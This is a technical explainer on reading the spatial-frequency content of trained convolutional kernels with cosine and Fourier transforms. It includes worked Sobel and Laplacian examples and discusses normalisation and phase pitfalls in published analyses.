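# Reading the spatial frequencies in learned filters with cosine and Fourier bases

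## Kernels, spatial frequency and changes of basis

A convolutional neural network processes an image by passing many small grids of numbers over it, layer after layer. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights. The grids are small enough, often three by three, that one can take any of them out of a trained network and look at it. Spectral analysis rewrites such a grid as a sum of simple wave patterns and measures how much of each pattern the grid contains. The usual tools are the discrete cosine transform and the discrete Fourier transform. Engineers had applied both to sound and pictures for decades before anyone tried them on network weights.

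### Kernels, filters and edges

A kernel is one such grid. It links one input channel to one output channel, where a channel is a single image-like array of numbers. A colour photograph enters the network as three channels (red, green and blue), and later layers commonly produce dozens or hundreds. The kernel slides over its input channel, and at each stop the network multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. The sum becomes one pixel of the result. Take this kernel:

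```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products sum to 0. Over a patch with brightness 0 in its left and middle columns and 10 in its right column, they sum to 30. Rotating that patch so that the bottom row is the bright one brings the sum back to 0. A kernel whose weights change from left to right responds to vertical edges, because brightness changes from left to right across them.

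It is easy to get this backwards, and the literature does not always help. Frija-Altarac (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a master's thesis on the geometry of learned kernels, offers "horizontal and vertical edges" as examples of spatial frequencies, and leaves the reader to work out which edge goes with which frequency. (A smaller trap: in mathematics, convolution flips the kernel before sliding it, while most deep-learning libraries skip the flip. The difference reverses the sign of some measurements below and leaves their size alone.)

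A layer usually has many input channels. To produce one output channel, it runs a separate kernel over each input channel and adds the results pixel by pixel. All the kernels that feed one output channel make up a filter. *DCT-Conv* (Chęciński and Wawrzyński, 2020) defines a filter this way, as a sequence of slices with one slice per channel, though many papers use "filter" and "kernel" interchangeably. The number of kernels grows quickly with the number of channels. Chęciński and Wawrzyński trained a version of VGG-16, an image classifier, on small colour pictures. Its first layer has 64 filters of three kernels each, and its second has 64 filters of 64 kernels each, or 4,096 kernels in total. The whole network has about 1.6 million kernels.

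Much interpretability work starts from a layer's activations, the numbers it outputs for a particular image. Researchers ask, for example, which regions of a photograph mattered to a classification, or what picture would make a given channel respond most strongly. Weights are fixed once training ends, so researchers can analyze them without any images. But a kernel's weights don't show what input it receives. A kernel in the tenth layer works on the output of the nine layers before it, and if the pattern it matches never appears there, it contributes almost nothing, even if its weights look striking.

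A kernel measures how well each patch matches it by computing their dot product, which is found by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. Among all patches with the same sum of squares, the dot product is largest for the one that is a positive multiple of the kernel. Shukla and Toews (2026), in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network*, therefore treat each filter as a template and compare it to the matched filter that signal engineers use to find a known signal in noise.

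### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel along a given direction. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of 1/8 cycle per pixel, and uniform brightness has a frequency of 0. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent along either axis is 1/2 cycle per pixel, because the fastest possible pattern alternates between +1 and −1 and so repeats every two pixels. A wave with a higher frequency has the same values at whole pixels as a slower wave. For example, a cosine wave of 3/4 cycle per pixel has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and so does a cosine wave of 1/4 cycle per pixel.

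A pixel here is one cell of the array being analyzed, and it has no fixed size in the world. To relate image frequencies to human vision, *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) had to use each picture's camera settings to convert cycles per pixel into cycles per degree of visual angle. Many networks also shrink their arrays from layer to layer, so one cell in a deep layer may stand for a stretch of eight or sixteen pixels in the photograph, and a "high-frequency" kernel there can correspond to a quite coarse pattern in the photograph.

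### Coefficients and energy

The arithmetic of changing basis fits into a kernel of only two weights. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a paper that shares its title with the thesis, use the kernel (0, 2), which splits as

(0, 2) = (1, 1) + (−1, 1).

The pattern (1, 1) adds two neighbouring pixels and the pattern (−1, 1) takes their difference. Any two-weight kernel is some amount of the one plus some amount of the other, and in only one way, which is what makes the pair a basis. (Both papers go on to build an analogy with relativistic physics on this split. The split itself is ordinary linear algebra and does not need the analogy.)

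The two patterns are also orthogonal, because their dot product, 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1, is zero. Dividing each by its length, √2, makes the basis orthonormal, meaning that its patterns are orthogonal and each has length one. The coefficient of a pattern, which is the amount of it in the kernel, is then the dot product of the pattern and the kernel. For the kernel (0, 2), the coefficients are (0 + 2)/√2 = √2 for the sum and (2 − 0)/√2 = √2 for the difference.

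The energy of a kernel is the sum of its squared weights, so the kernel (0, 2) has energy 0² + 2² = 4. Its squared coefficients are 2 and 2, which also add up to 4. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients of any kernel in an orthonormal basis sum to its energy. This holds because each cross term in the squared sum of patterns contains the dot product of two different patterns, which is zero. Each pattern therefore has a share of the kernel's energy, and for (0, 2) the sum and difference patterns have half each. For (3, 1), the coefficients are 4/√2 and −2/√2, the energies are 8 and 2, and the sum pattern has 80% of the total.

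Without the division by √2, the squared coefficients no longer add up to the kernel's energy. The raw dot products of (0, 2) with (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are both 2, and their squares add up to 8, twice the kernel's energy. Even when the energy shares are right, they describe only the weights. Parseval's identity gives no reason to think that the pattern with the most energy matters most to what the network does.

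### The two transforms

Longer kernels need more patterns, and each transform defines them with a formula. Here k(0), k(1), …, k(N − 1) are the weights in a row of length N.

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, exists in several types. Type II is the common one, and in its orthonormal form, which Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2020), in *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform*, give for two dimensions, the coefficients of a row are

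C(u) = a(u) · Σ k(x) · cos( π(2x + 1)u / 2N ),

with the sum running over x = 0, …, N − 1, and with a(0) = √(1/N) and a(u) = √(2/N) for every other u. Pattern number u goes through u/2 cycles over the length of the kernel, so its frequency is u/2N cycles per pixel. With three weights the frequencies are 0, 1/6 and 1/3, and the patterns, before scaling, are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). A 3×3 kernel has nine patterns, one for each pairing of a horizontal with a vertical one.

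Authors differ on the scale factors a(u), so anyone who computes energies should check which version a paper or software library uses. Chęciński and Wawrzyński omit the factors from both the forward and inverse formulas. Omitting them from the forward formula is legitimate, and makes the zero-frequency coefficient the plain sum of the weights. But with the factors missing from the inverse too, the printed formulas do not undo each other. For example, applying the forward formula and then the inverse to (0, 2) gives (1, 3).

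The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, uses complex exponentials:

F(u) = Σ k(x) · e^(−2πiux/N),

where i is the square root of −1 and e^(−iθ) is shorthand for cos θ − i sin θ. Pattern u goes through u whole cycles, so its frequency is u/N cycles per pixel, and division by √N makes the basis orthonormal. The coefficients are complex numbers even though the weights are real. They come in mirrored pairs, and the angle of each one, its phase, records where the wave sits.

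The two transforms treat the ends of the kernel differently. Fourier patterns complete whole cycles, as if the kernel were a ring with its last weight next to its first. Cosine patterns can also stop halfway through a cycle, so a plain slope such as (1, 0, −1) is a single cosine pattern, while on a ring it has a sudden jump where its ends meet. The frequency assigned to a kernel therefore depends on the basis as well as on the kernel, even when the patterns are the same. With two weights, both transforms use (1, 1) and (1, −1), but (1, −1) is half a cycle at frequency 1/4 in the cosine transform and a full cycle at the highest possible frequency, 1/2, in the Fourier transform.

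### Why anyone changes basis

It is hard to see a pattern in a kernel's nine raw weights. The smaller kernel (5, 2, −1) is twice (1, 1, 1) plus three times (1, 0, −1), with no (1, −2, 1) component, so 40% of its energy is in the constant and 60% is in the slope. A careful reader can see that at a glance with three weights, but nobody can with a million kernels of nine weights each. A table of their coefficients can be sorted, averaged and compared between layers.

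The preference for wave patterns comes from work on photographs. The power spectrum of an image gives the energy at each spatial frequency. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) uses the example of a picture of large tree trunks with little leaf detail, which has its power at low frequencies. Finer detail shifts power to higher frequencies. Over large and varied collections of images, the power spectrum follows a power law, which the literature has reported since 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). One explanation is that a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law.

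Measured power in natural images falls roughly as one over the spatial frequency squared. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope of about −2 for randomly chosen patches from a standard image collection. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches of one photograph of the Botswana savanna. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* reports a falloff nearer to one over the frequency, but it sums power over all orientations, where others average it. The results are compatible because the number of components summed grows in proportion to the frequency, which changes the slope from −2 to −1.

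A slope of −2 means that every doubling of frequency contains equal energy. In a patch 512 pixels wide, the frequencies run from 1/512 to 1/2, which is eight doublings, and six of them lie below 1/8. If the slope held over that whole range, three quarters of the energy, excluding average brightness, would be in about a sixteenth of the available frequencies. But the spectrum is a coarse summary. In the savanna photograph, it hardly differed between patches with visibly different content.

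The JPEG image format, defined in the International Telecommunication Union's *Recommendation T.81* (1992), exploits this imbalance. The encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, computes the 64 cosine coefficients of each block, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally coarser for high frequencies, so most of the small coefficients there round to zero and take almost no space to store.

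The cosine transform was then less than twenty years old. Nasir Ahmed, T. Natarajan and K. R. Rao published it in January 1974, and Ahmed had conceived it in 1972, according to Wang and Mukherjee's *The Discrete Cosine Transform and Its Impact on Visual Compression* (2023). Engineers already had an optimal method for packing energy into few coefficients, the Karhunen–Loève transform, but it derives its patterns from the statistics of each signal and has no fast algorithm. The cosine transform uses fixed patterns, yet it packed energy almost as well as the optimum, and better than the Fourier transform, on signals whose neighbouring samples are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Ahmed later recalled that they submitted the article as a correspondence item to publish it quickly, with no idea how widely people would use the transform.

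Trained kernels need not have the same frequency content as photographs. The edge kernel above, for example, has weights that sum to zero, so it discards average brightness. "Low" also means something different for a short kernel. In a row of three weights, the lowest cosine frequency above zero is 1/6, which is already higher than the 1/8 below which most of a photograph's energy lies. Whether kernels favour the lower frequencies within their own short range has to be measured.

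### Three uses that need keeping apart

To read the spatial frequencies in a trained kernel, the analyst applies a cosine or Fourier transform to its weights without changing the network. For a 3×3 kernel, the coefficients describe the same nine weights in a different basis. The transform loses no information, so any mistake comes from interpreting the coefficients.

Restricting what a kernel can learn means changing the network before training. Chęciński and Wawrzyński train cosine coefficients instead of weights and hold a random selection of them at zero. Ulicny and colleagues filter the input with fixed cosine patterns and train only the numbers that combine the results. They show that this is equivalent to building a kernel from those numbers and filtering once. A layer with all nine patterns can still form every 3×3 kernel, so the designer restricts it by dropping patterns. Keeping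 only the three lowest-frequency patterns leaves three trained numbers per kernel. If the network still classifies well, three patterns are enough for the task, though a network free to use all nine might not have settled on those three.

Fourier coefficients also serve a separate purpose, which is to speed up computation. Sliding a kernel over an image is equivalent, once the borders are handled, to multiplying their Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965 according to IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2022), computes those coefficients quickly. A 2015 method by Rippel and colleagues stores filters in Fourier form so that training converges in fewer steps. Frija-Altarac remarks that full Fourier methods of this sort "yield little insight into filter geometry", and a layer that multiplies in the Fourier domain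 can hold exactly the same kernels as one that slides them pixel by pixel.

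## Computing and reading a kernel's cosine coefficients

Two matrix multiplications turn the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel into its nine cosine coefficients. The harder part is keeping track of how the coefficients are scaled and which index belongs to which direction, and published formulas differ on both.

### The procedure

The procedure needs a matrix C whose rows are the cosine patterns for three weights, each scaled to length one. The right-hand column gives their frequencies in cycles per pixel:

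```
1/√3    1/√3    1/√3        0
1/√2    0      -1/√2        1/6
1/√6   -2/√6    1/√6        1/3
```

Cᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. To analyze one kernel:

1. Write the kernel's nine weights as a matrix K, with the top row first.
2. Compute C K Cᵀ. Its nine entries are the coefficients.
3. Square each coefficient.
4. Divide each square by the sum of all nine squares. The results are the energy shares.
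5. Number the rows and columns from 0. The entry in column u and row v is the coefficient c(u, v), which belongs to the pattern with horizontal frequency u/6 and vertical frequency v/6.

In step 2, the product K Cᵀ replaces every row of the kernel with that row's three coefficients, and multiplying by C then does the same to every column. Starting with the columns gives the same answer. Step 3 discards the signs, so the output of step 2 is worth saving.

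A trained layer stores all its kernels in one four-dimensional array, and the transform should be applied only along the two spatial axes. Chęciński and Wawrzyński transform each kernel separately because they expect some regularity in how weights vary across space, but see less reason to expect it across channel numbers. A 1×1 kernel has only a constant coefficient, so it has no spatial frequencies to analyze. Such kernels can hold a large share of a network's weights. In the version of ResNet50 (a deep image classifier) that Chęciński and Wawrzyński trained, they hold 12.1 million of the 23.7 million weights.

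They also put the row coordinate first in their formula, so their coefficient (1, 0) measures a slope from top to bottom, which is (0, 1) in the order used here. You can quickly check which order a piece of software uses by giving it the kernel with three rows of (−1, 0, 1). This kernel changes only from left to right, so all of its energy should land in the horizontal gradient component.

### The nine patterns

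Each 3×3 pattern is the product of a horizontal pattern and a vertical one. The table lists each pattern's weights row by row, from top to bottom, before they are divided by the pattern's length.

| (u, v) | Weights | Length | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 3 | Uniform |
| (1, 0) | 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 | √6 | Slope from left to right |
| (0, 1) | 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 −1 −1 | √6 | Slope from top to bottom |
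| (2, 0) | 1 −2 1 / 1 −2 1 / 1 −2 1 | √18 | Vertical stripe |
| (0, 2) | 1 1 1 / −2 −2 −2 / 1 1 1 | √18 | Horizontal stripe |
| (1, 1) | 1 0 −1 / 0 0 0 / −1 0 1 | 2 | Saddle: one pair of opposite corners against the other |
| (2, 1) | 1 −2 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 2 −1 | √12 | Vertical stripe that reverses from top to bottom |
| (1, 2) | 1 0 −1 / −2 0 2 / 1 0 −1 | √12 | Left-to-right slope that reverses in the middle row |
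| (2, 2) | 1 −2 1 / −2 4 −2 / 1 −2 1 | 6 | Centre and corners against the other four positions |

Convolution is linear, so a kernel's output is the sum of these nine patterns' outputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. The constant pattern blurs the image. Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2018), in *Harmonic Networks*, note that filtering with it is equivalent, up to a scale factor, to average pooling, which replaces each patch by its mean. The constant pattern's coefficient is the sum of the kernel's nine weights divided by 3. The two gradient components respond to a difference in brightness between opposite sides of the patch, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) respond to lines.

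The four patterns with two nonzero indices have no single direction. Each is a product cos a · cos b, which equals ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b), the sum of two waves along different diagonals. The saddle pattern, for instance, contains equal amounts of both.

"Low frequency" therefore needs a rule for ordering patterns in two dimensions. Ulicny and colleagues rank them by u + v, which gives groups of one, two and three patterns. A designer who wants a triangle of coefficients can stop there, with six. This rule ranks (1, 1) equal with (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the waves in (1, 1), measured along the diagonal, have a frequency of √2/6, or 0.24 cycles per pixel, against 0.33 for the two striped patterns. Frija-Altarac's thesis adds (1, 1) before the stripes when it builds kernels up from low frequencies. The choice of rule doesn't affect the first three components, but it does affect any claim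 about "the lowest four".

### The Sobel and Laplacian kernels

The horizontal Sobel kernel is a standard hand-designed detector of vertical edges:

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

Its rows are multiples of (−1, 0, 1), which is −√2 times the scaled slope pattern and contains nothing else. The product K Cᵀ therefore has a single nonzero column, (−√2, −2√2, −√2). Multiplying that column by C gives −4√2/√3 = −3.27 for the constant, 0 for the slope and 2√2/√6 = 1.15 for the last pattern. The full set of coefficients is:

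```
0   -3.27   0
0    0      0
0    1.15   0
```

The squared coefficients are 10.67 and 1.33, which add up to 12, as the squared weights do. So 88.9% of the energy is in (1, 0) and 11.1% is in (1, 2).

The plain edge kernel, with three equal rows of (−1, 0, 1), has all its energy in the (1, 0) component. The Sobel kernel has a heavier middle row, so it also has a (1, 2) component, which strengthens the middle row and weakens the outer two. Calculating how strongly the kernel passes a wave of a given frequency is a separate step. The kernel's Fourier coefficients are complex numbers and have to be interpreted differently.

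The Laplacian kernel responds where a pixel differs from its surroundings. The common version has −4 at its centre:

```
0    1   0
1   -4   1
0    1   0
```

Its top and bottom rows, (0, 1, 0), have the coefficients 0.58, 0 and −0.82. The middle row has −1.15, 0 and 4.08. Transforming the columns of these numbers gives:

```
0      0    1.41
0      0    0
1.41   0   -4.00
```

The squared coefficients are 2 for (2, 0), 2 for (0, 2) and 16 for (2, 2), or 10%, 10% and 80% of the total of 20. The constant component and the two gradient components are all zero, so a reader who looked only at those three would conclude that the kernel was empty.

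Kernels called Laplacian can have different cosine coefficients. Another one has −8 at its centre and 1 in the other eight positions, with 25% of its energy in each of the two stripe patterns and 50% in (2, 2). The notation can also be confusing, because Frija-Altarac uses ∇² for the single stripe patterns, while in calculus it usually means the Laplacian, which combines both directions.

### Signs and orientation

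Energy shares cannot distinguish these two kernels, which detect lines along opposite diagonals:

```
1   0   0        0   0   1
0   1   0        0   1   0
0   0   1        1   0   0
```

Both kernels have a third of their energy in each of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). They differ only in c(1, 1), which is +1 for the left kernel and −1 for the right one. Reversing the sign of the Sobel kernel's smaller coefficient also changes the kernel without changing its energy shares, which remain 88.9% and 11.1%. The result is proportional to a kernel with the rows (−5, 0, 5), (−2, 0, 2) and (−5, 0, 5), whose middle row is now the weakest.

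Reversing the sign of every coefficient negates the kernel, which in purely linear filtering would only negate the output. But most convolutional networks follow each convolution with rectification, which sets negative values to zero. After rectification, the Sobel kernel detects edges that are brighter on the right, while its negative detects edges that are brighter on the left.

The signs of the two gradient components also determine which way a kernel slopes. The direction in which its weights increase, measured anticlockwise from rightward, is

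θ = atan2( c(0, 1), −c(1, 0) ),

where atan2(b, a) is the arctangent that returns the angle of the point (a, b) over the full circle. The minus sign is there because the (1, 0) pattern falls from left to right, so a kernel that rises to the right has a negative coefficient. The (0, 1) pattern falls from top to bottom, which means that it already rises upward. For the Sobel kernel, θ = atan2(0, 3.27) = 0°. The edge it detects runs at right angles to this, so it is vertical.

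A diagonal example shows both components at work:

```
 0    1   2
-1    0   1
-2   -1   0
```

The kernel's gradient coefficients are c(1, 0) = −2.45 and c(0, 1) = 2.45. Their squares are both 6 and together account for all of the kernel's energy. The angle is 45°, towards the upper right. The ordinary arctangent of c(0, 1)/c(1, 0) would be −45°, which has the wrong sign for these axes. It would also be −45° for the kernel's negative, so it cannot distinguish a slope from its opposite.

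Frija-Altarac also runs the calculation in reverse, building a gradient at any chosen angle θ as ∇x cos θ + ∇y sin θ. This gradient has the same energy at every angle because ∇x and ∇y are orthogonal and have equal length.

The angle θ is reliable only when the gradient coefficients are not too small. Both are zero for the Laplacian, so θ is undefined, though software may well return 0°. A kernel with three rows of (−1, 2, −1) detects vertical lines, so it has an orientation, but all its energy is in (2, 0) and its gradient coefficients are also zero. An angle should therefore be reported with the gradient's length, √(c(1, 0)² + c(0, 1)²), or the gradient's share of the kernel's energy. In Frija-Altarac's count of orientations, kernels with little antisymmetric weight contribute less.

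### A kernel as a point

Frija-Altarac plots each kernel as a point in three-dimensional space, with its constant component as the height and its two gradient components as the position on a horizontal plane. A pure blur lies on the vertical axis. The Sobel kernel lies on the plane, 3.27 units from the centre, and its angle on the plane gives its orientation. A filter with 64 input channels becomes a cloud of 64 points, so a reader can see at a glance whether its kernels share a direction.

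A kernel's squared distance from the origin, divided by its energy, is the share of its energy that the plot captures. This share is 88.9% for the Sobel kernel. The Laplacian is at the origin, where it looks the same as a kernel of zeros.

The thesis describes two different plots. The one in the text uses the three coefficients as coordinates, while the one in the example's caption uses the kernel's whole symmetric part as the height and its whole antisymmetric part as the distance from the axis. The symmetric part here is the kernel with each weight replaced by the average of all weights at the same distance from the centre, and the antisymmetric part is the remainder. The saddle pattern therefore counts as antisymmetric, even though a half-turn leaves it unchanged.

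The two plots can disagree badly, and the thesis's own example kernel shows how much:

```
-2    2   -1
 1   -1    3
-1    0    0
```

The kernel's energy is 21, with 14 in the symmetric part and 7 in the antisymmetric part, so the caption's version puts it at a height of √14 = 3.74 and a distance of √7 = 2.65. But its weights sum to 1, so its constant component is only 0.33, and its gradient components are −1.63 and 0. These three coefficients together have 13% of the energy, while the (2, 2) coefficient alone has 53%. Frija-Altarac and Toews justify the approximation on the grounds that low frequencies dominate in trained kernels. It may work well for most trained kernels, but readers of such a plot need to know which quantities are on the axes.

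To find one orientation for a whole filter, Frija-Altarac computes the covariance matrix of its points on the plane and takes the leading eigenvector, the direction in which the points are most spread out. This works when the filter's kernels point in opposite directions, although averaging their positions would cancel them out.

However, covariance measures spread around the mean, so it can give the wrong axis when all the kernels point the same way. For example, kernels at (−3, 0.5), (−3, 0) and (−3, −0.5) all have nearly horizontal gradients, but they differ only in their vertical coordinate, so the leading eigenvector is vertical. Without subtracting the mean, the calculation measures spread around the origin and gives the horizontal axis. The thesis reports that first-layer filters with strong gradients tend to have kernels that agree in direction, so this choice matters most for them.

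### The normalisation error

All these readings assume patterns of length one. The scale factors in the cosine formula give the patterns equal length, which energy shares depend on. Chęciński and Wawrzyński omit these factors, as does Frija-Altarac's thesis. Ulicny and colleagues include them and give orthogonality as the reason, but the cosine patterns are orthogonal even without the factors.

Without scaling, the squared lengths of the three one-dimensional patterns are 3, 3/2 and 3/2. Multiplying them in pairs gives a squared length of 9 for the constant pattern, 4.5 for each of the four patterns with one nonzero index, and 2.25 for each of the other four. Each unscaled squared coefficient is too large by a factor of its pattern's squared length, so the formula gives the constant pattern four times the weight of (2, 2).

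A kernel of independent random weights with mean zero and equal variance favors no frequency, so it shows the size of the bias. In an orthonormal basis, all nine coefficients have the same expected square, so the constant and two gradient components should have 3/9 of the energy, or 33.3%. With the unscaled formula, their expected energy is proportional to 9 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 18, out of a total of 9 + 4 × 4.5 + 4 × 2.25 = 36, or 50%.

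| Kernel | Components | Correct share | Share with unscaled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | (1, 0) | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| Sobel | (1, 2) | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Laplacian, centre −4 | (2, 0) and (0, 2) together | 20% | 33.3% |
| Laplacian, centre −4 | (2, 2) | 80% | 66.7% |
| Random, expected energy | Constant and both gradients | 33.3% | 50% |

The error always favours the lower frequencies, which is the result most analysts hope to find. The 62% share that Frija-Altarac and Toews report for ResNet50 is nearly double the correct baseline but only modestly above the incorrect one.

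One way to catch the mistake is to compare the sum of the squared coefficients with the sum of the squared weights, which should be equal by Parseval's identity. This has to be done before dividing by the total, because afterward the shares add up to 100% whatever the scaling. For the Sobel kernel, the unscaled formula gives 51 where the weights give 12. For the Laplacian, it gives 54 where they give 20. The ratios, 4.25 and 2.7, differ, so the patterns have unequal lengths. A constant ratio other than 1 would be harmless, because a factor common to all nine coefficients cancels out of the shares.

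An even quicker test is to transform the kernel with ones on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The orthonormal transform leaves it unchanged because C Cᵀ is the identity matrix. The unscaled transform gives 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the diagonal.

The random-kernel check tests the whole pipeline, including any averaging. If the energy in each component is added up over ten thousand kernels of normally distributed weights with mean zero, each of the nine shares should be 11.1%, give or take a few tenths of a percentage point. Many random number generators produce values between 0 and 1 by default, and their mean of 1/2 would put 78% of the energy in the constant component even with correct scaling. Averaging the kernels' individual shares instead of adding up their energy changes the unscaled formula's result for the three lowest components from 50% to about 46.5%, but the correct formula gives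 33.3% either way.

This check also helps in interpreting published results. Frija-Altarac prints the unscaled formula but finds energy spread evenly across the nine components of randomly initialized kernels. Unscaled coefficients could not produce that even spread, so the thesis's energy measurements presumably come from a correctly scaled transform.

### Larger kernels

For an N×N kernel, C has N rows and the procedure is the same. A 7×7 kernel, such as those in the first layer of ResNet50, has 49 coefficients. Index u corresponds to u/14 cycles per pixel, so the horizontal gradient component has a frequency of 1/14, compared with 1/6 in a 3×3 kernel. Comparing kernels of different sizes by index is therefore misleading. If a pattern's overall frequency is the square root of the sum of its squared horizontal and vertical frequencies, eight of the 49 patterns have a frequency of 1/6 or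 less. These eight are the fairer counterpart to the three lowest patterns of a 3×3 kernel.

The random baseline also falls as the kernel gets larger. The constant and gradient components of a random 7×7 kernel have 3/49 of its energy, or 6.1%, so a share of 30% would be a strong concentration in a 7×7 kernel but slightly less than chance in a 3×3 kernel. The unscaled formula inflates the baseline to 8/(N + 1)², which is 12.5% for N = 7. This error is smaller than the one for N = 3 in percentage points, but larger in proportion to the correct baseline.

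The baseline for symmetry also changes with kernel size. Frija-Altarac derives the distribution of the antisymmetric share for random kernels, and its mean rises from 67% for 3×3 kernels to 76% for 5×5 and 80% for 7×7. In the version of the plot that uses whole symmetric and antisymmetric parts, larger random kernels therefore tend to lie closer to the plane even before training.

The gradient pattern is a straight slope over three weights, but over seven it is half a cosine wave that flattens towards both ends. A straight slope of seven weights still has 98.9% of its energy in the gradient component, so for smooth kernels this component can still be read as a slope.

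It fails for small details. In a row of three, the weights (−1, 0, 1) are pure gradient. In the middle of a row of seven, with two zeros on each side, only 10.8% of their energy is in the gradient component, while 54.3% is at u = 3 and 34.9% is at u = 5. The detector still computes the same thing on the same three pixels. Moving it off centre also changes the shares, because the cosine coefficients have to encode its position as well. Frija-Altarac and Toews expect the higher components to become more important in larger filters, and this effect would contribute to that even if the network had learned nothing finer than a simple edge.

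For kernels over volumes, such as medical scans, Shukla and Toews give the same formula with a third cosine for depth. A 3×3×3 kernel has 27 coefficients, including the constant and three gradient components. In a random kernel, these four contain 4/27 of the energy, or 14.8%.

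## Why the Fourier coefficients of the same kernel are harder to read

Frija-Altarac's thesis recommends the cosine transform for looking at filters, although the Fourier transform describes a kernel just as completely. Each cosine coefficient is one real number that belongs to one pattern, while Fourier coefficients come in complex conjugate pairs, "complicating analysis". The Fourier transform also treats the kernel as if its two ends were joined, so if they differ, it needs many high-frequency coefficients to represent the jump between them. Both points are correct, but the second has no effect on a row of three weights.

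### One edge detector, three different coefficients

Every row of the horizontal Sobel kernel is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1). If its positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, as in the usual formula, its Fourier coefficient for u = 1 is

F(1) = −1 + e^(−4πi/3) = −1.5 + 0.866i.

Numbering the positions −1, 0 and 1 instead puts the origin at the centre weight and gives

F(1) = −e^(2πi/3) + e^(−2πi/3) = −1.732i.

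With the origin at the last weight, the coefficient is 1.5 + 0.866i. The weights and the magnitude, √3, are the same each time, but the phase changes from 150° to −90° to 30°. Moving the origin one pixel to the right adds 360° × u/N to the phase, which is 120° here.

The same thing happens with the whole Sobel kernel. Here are its nine Fourier coefficients for two choices of origin, with u increasing to the right and v increasing downward:

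```
Origin at the top-left weight
0   -6.00+3.46i   -6.00-3.46i
0    1.50+0.87i         1.73i
0        -1.73i    1.50-0.87i

Origin at the centre weight
0   -6.93i   6.93i
0   -1.73i   1.73i
0   -1.73i   1.73i
```

The second array is much easier to read. All of its entries are imaginary or zero, which means that the kernel changes sign under a half-turn. When the origin is at the centre, the real parts describe the component of a kernel that a half-turn leaves unchanged, and the imaginary parts describe the component that changes sign. Frija-Altarac and Toews call these the even and odd components. The odd component's share of the energy is the sum of the squared imaginary parts divided by the sum of the squared magnitudes, which is 100% for the Sobel kernel. The same calculation on the first array gives 29%, but that figure doesn't measure the odd component's share.

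FFT routines normally put the origin at the first weight, so they return the first array. In NumPy, a Python library, applying `ifftshift` to the kernel before the transform moves the origin to the centre. `fftshift` puts the origin in the wrong place for kernels of odd width. For (−1, 0, 1), it puts the origin at the last weight, which gives the coefficient 1.5 + 0.866i.

The cosine transform avoids this choice because its formula fixes each pattern's position relative to the ends of the kernel. Shifting the weights cyclically changes the phases of the Fourier coefficients but not their magnitudes, so Frija-Altarac's description of the Fourier transform as "cyclical-shift invariant" is true only of the magnitudes.

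### Why the coefficients come in pairs

A 3×3 kernel has nine complex Fourier coefficients, with 18 real and imaginary parts in total, but only nine weights, so half of the Fourier output is redundant. For whole-number positions x, the waves e^(−2πi(N−u)x/N) and e^(2πiux/N) are equal because their phases differ by a whole number of turns. When the weights are real, F(N − u) is therefore the complex conjugate of F(u), the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed.

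In two dimensions, F(u, v) is paired with F(N − u, N − v), where an index of N counts as 0. For a 3×3 kernel, the pairs are (1, 0) with (2, 0), (0, 1) with (0, 2), (1, 1) with (2, 2), and (1, 2) with (2, 1). Each pair holds two independent real numbers, so the four pairs hold eight, and the constant component is the ninth.

The index 2 is easy to misread. In the cosine transform, (2, 0) is the vertical stripe, a different pattern from the slope at (1, 0). In the Fourier transform of a 3×3 kernel, (2, 0) is the conjugate of (1, 0), so it adds no information, and both have a frequency of 1/3 cycle per pixel. Frija-Altarac's description of a conjugate pair as "sine and cosine at each frequency" is also slightly inaccurate, because the real and imaginary parts of either coefficient give the amounts of cosine and sine.

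The redundancy can also distort energy shares. Many FFT libraries have a faster routine for real input that returns only one coefficient from each pair. For the row (5, 2, −1), the full Fourier transform has squared magnitudes of 36, 27 and 27, which correctly gives the constant component 40% of the energy. If the last coefficient is missing, that share comes out as 36/63, or 57%. Counting each paired coefficient twice corrects the error.

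### Magnitude and phase

A conjugate pair adds one real wave to the row:

(2/N) · |F(u)| · cos( 2πux/N + φ ),

where |F(u)| is the magnitude and φ is the phase. The magnitude sets the height of the wave and the phase sets the position of its crests. For (−1, 0, 1), with the origin at the first weight, this is 1.155 cos(120°x + 150°), which has the values −1, 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2.

Published spectra often show only magnitudes, which are real and don't depend on the origin, but different kernels can have identical magnitudes. For example, the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) and the line detector (1, −2, 1), divided by √3 to give it the same energy, both have a constant component of 0 and a magnitude of √3 at u = 1 and u = 2. Only their phases distinguish them. With the origin at the centre, the phase at u = 1 is −90° for the edge detector and 180° for the line detector.

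No choice of weights can get around this. A row of three has only one Fourier frequency above zero, so any two rows with zero sum and equal energy have the same magnitudes. Cosine energy shares do separate these two detectors, with 100% in the gradient component for one and 100% in the stripe component for the other. (They lose the sign, as magnitudes do.)

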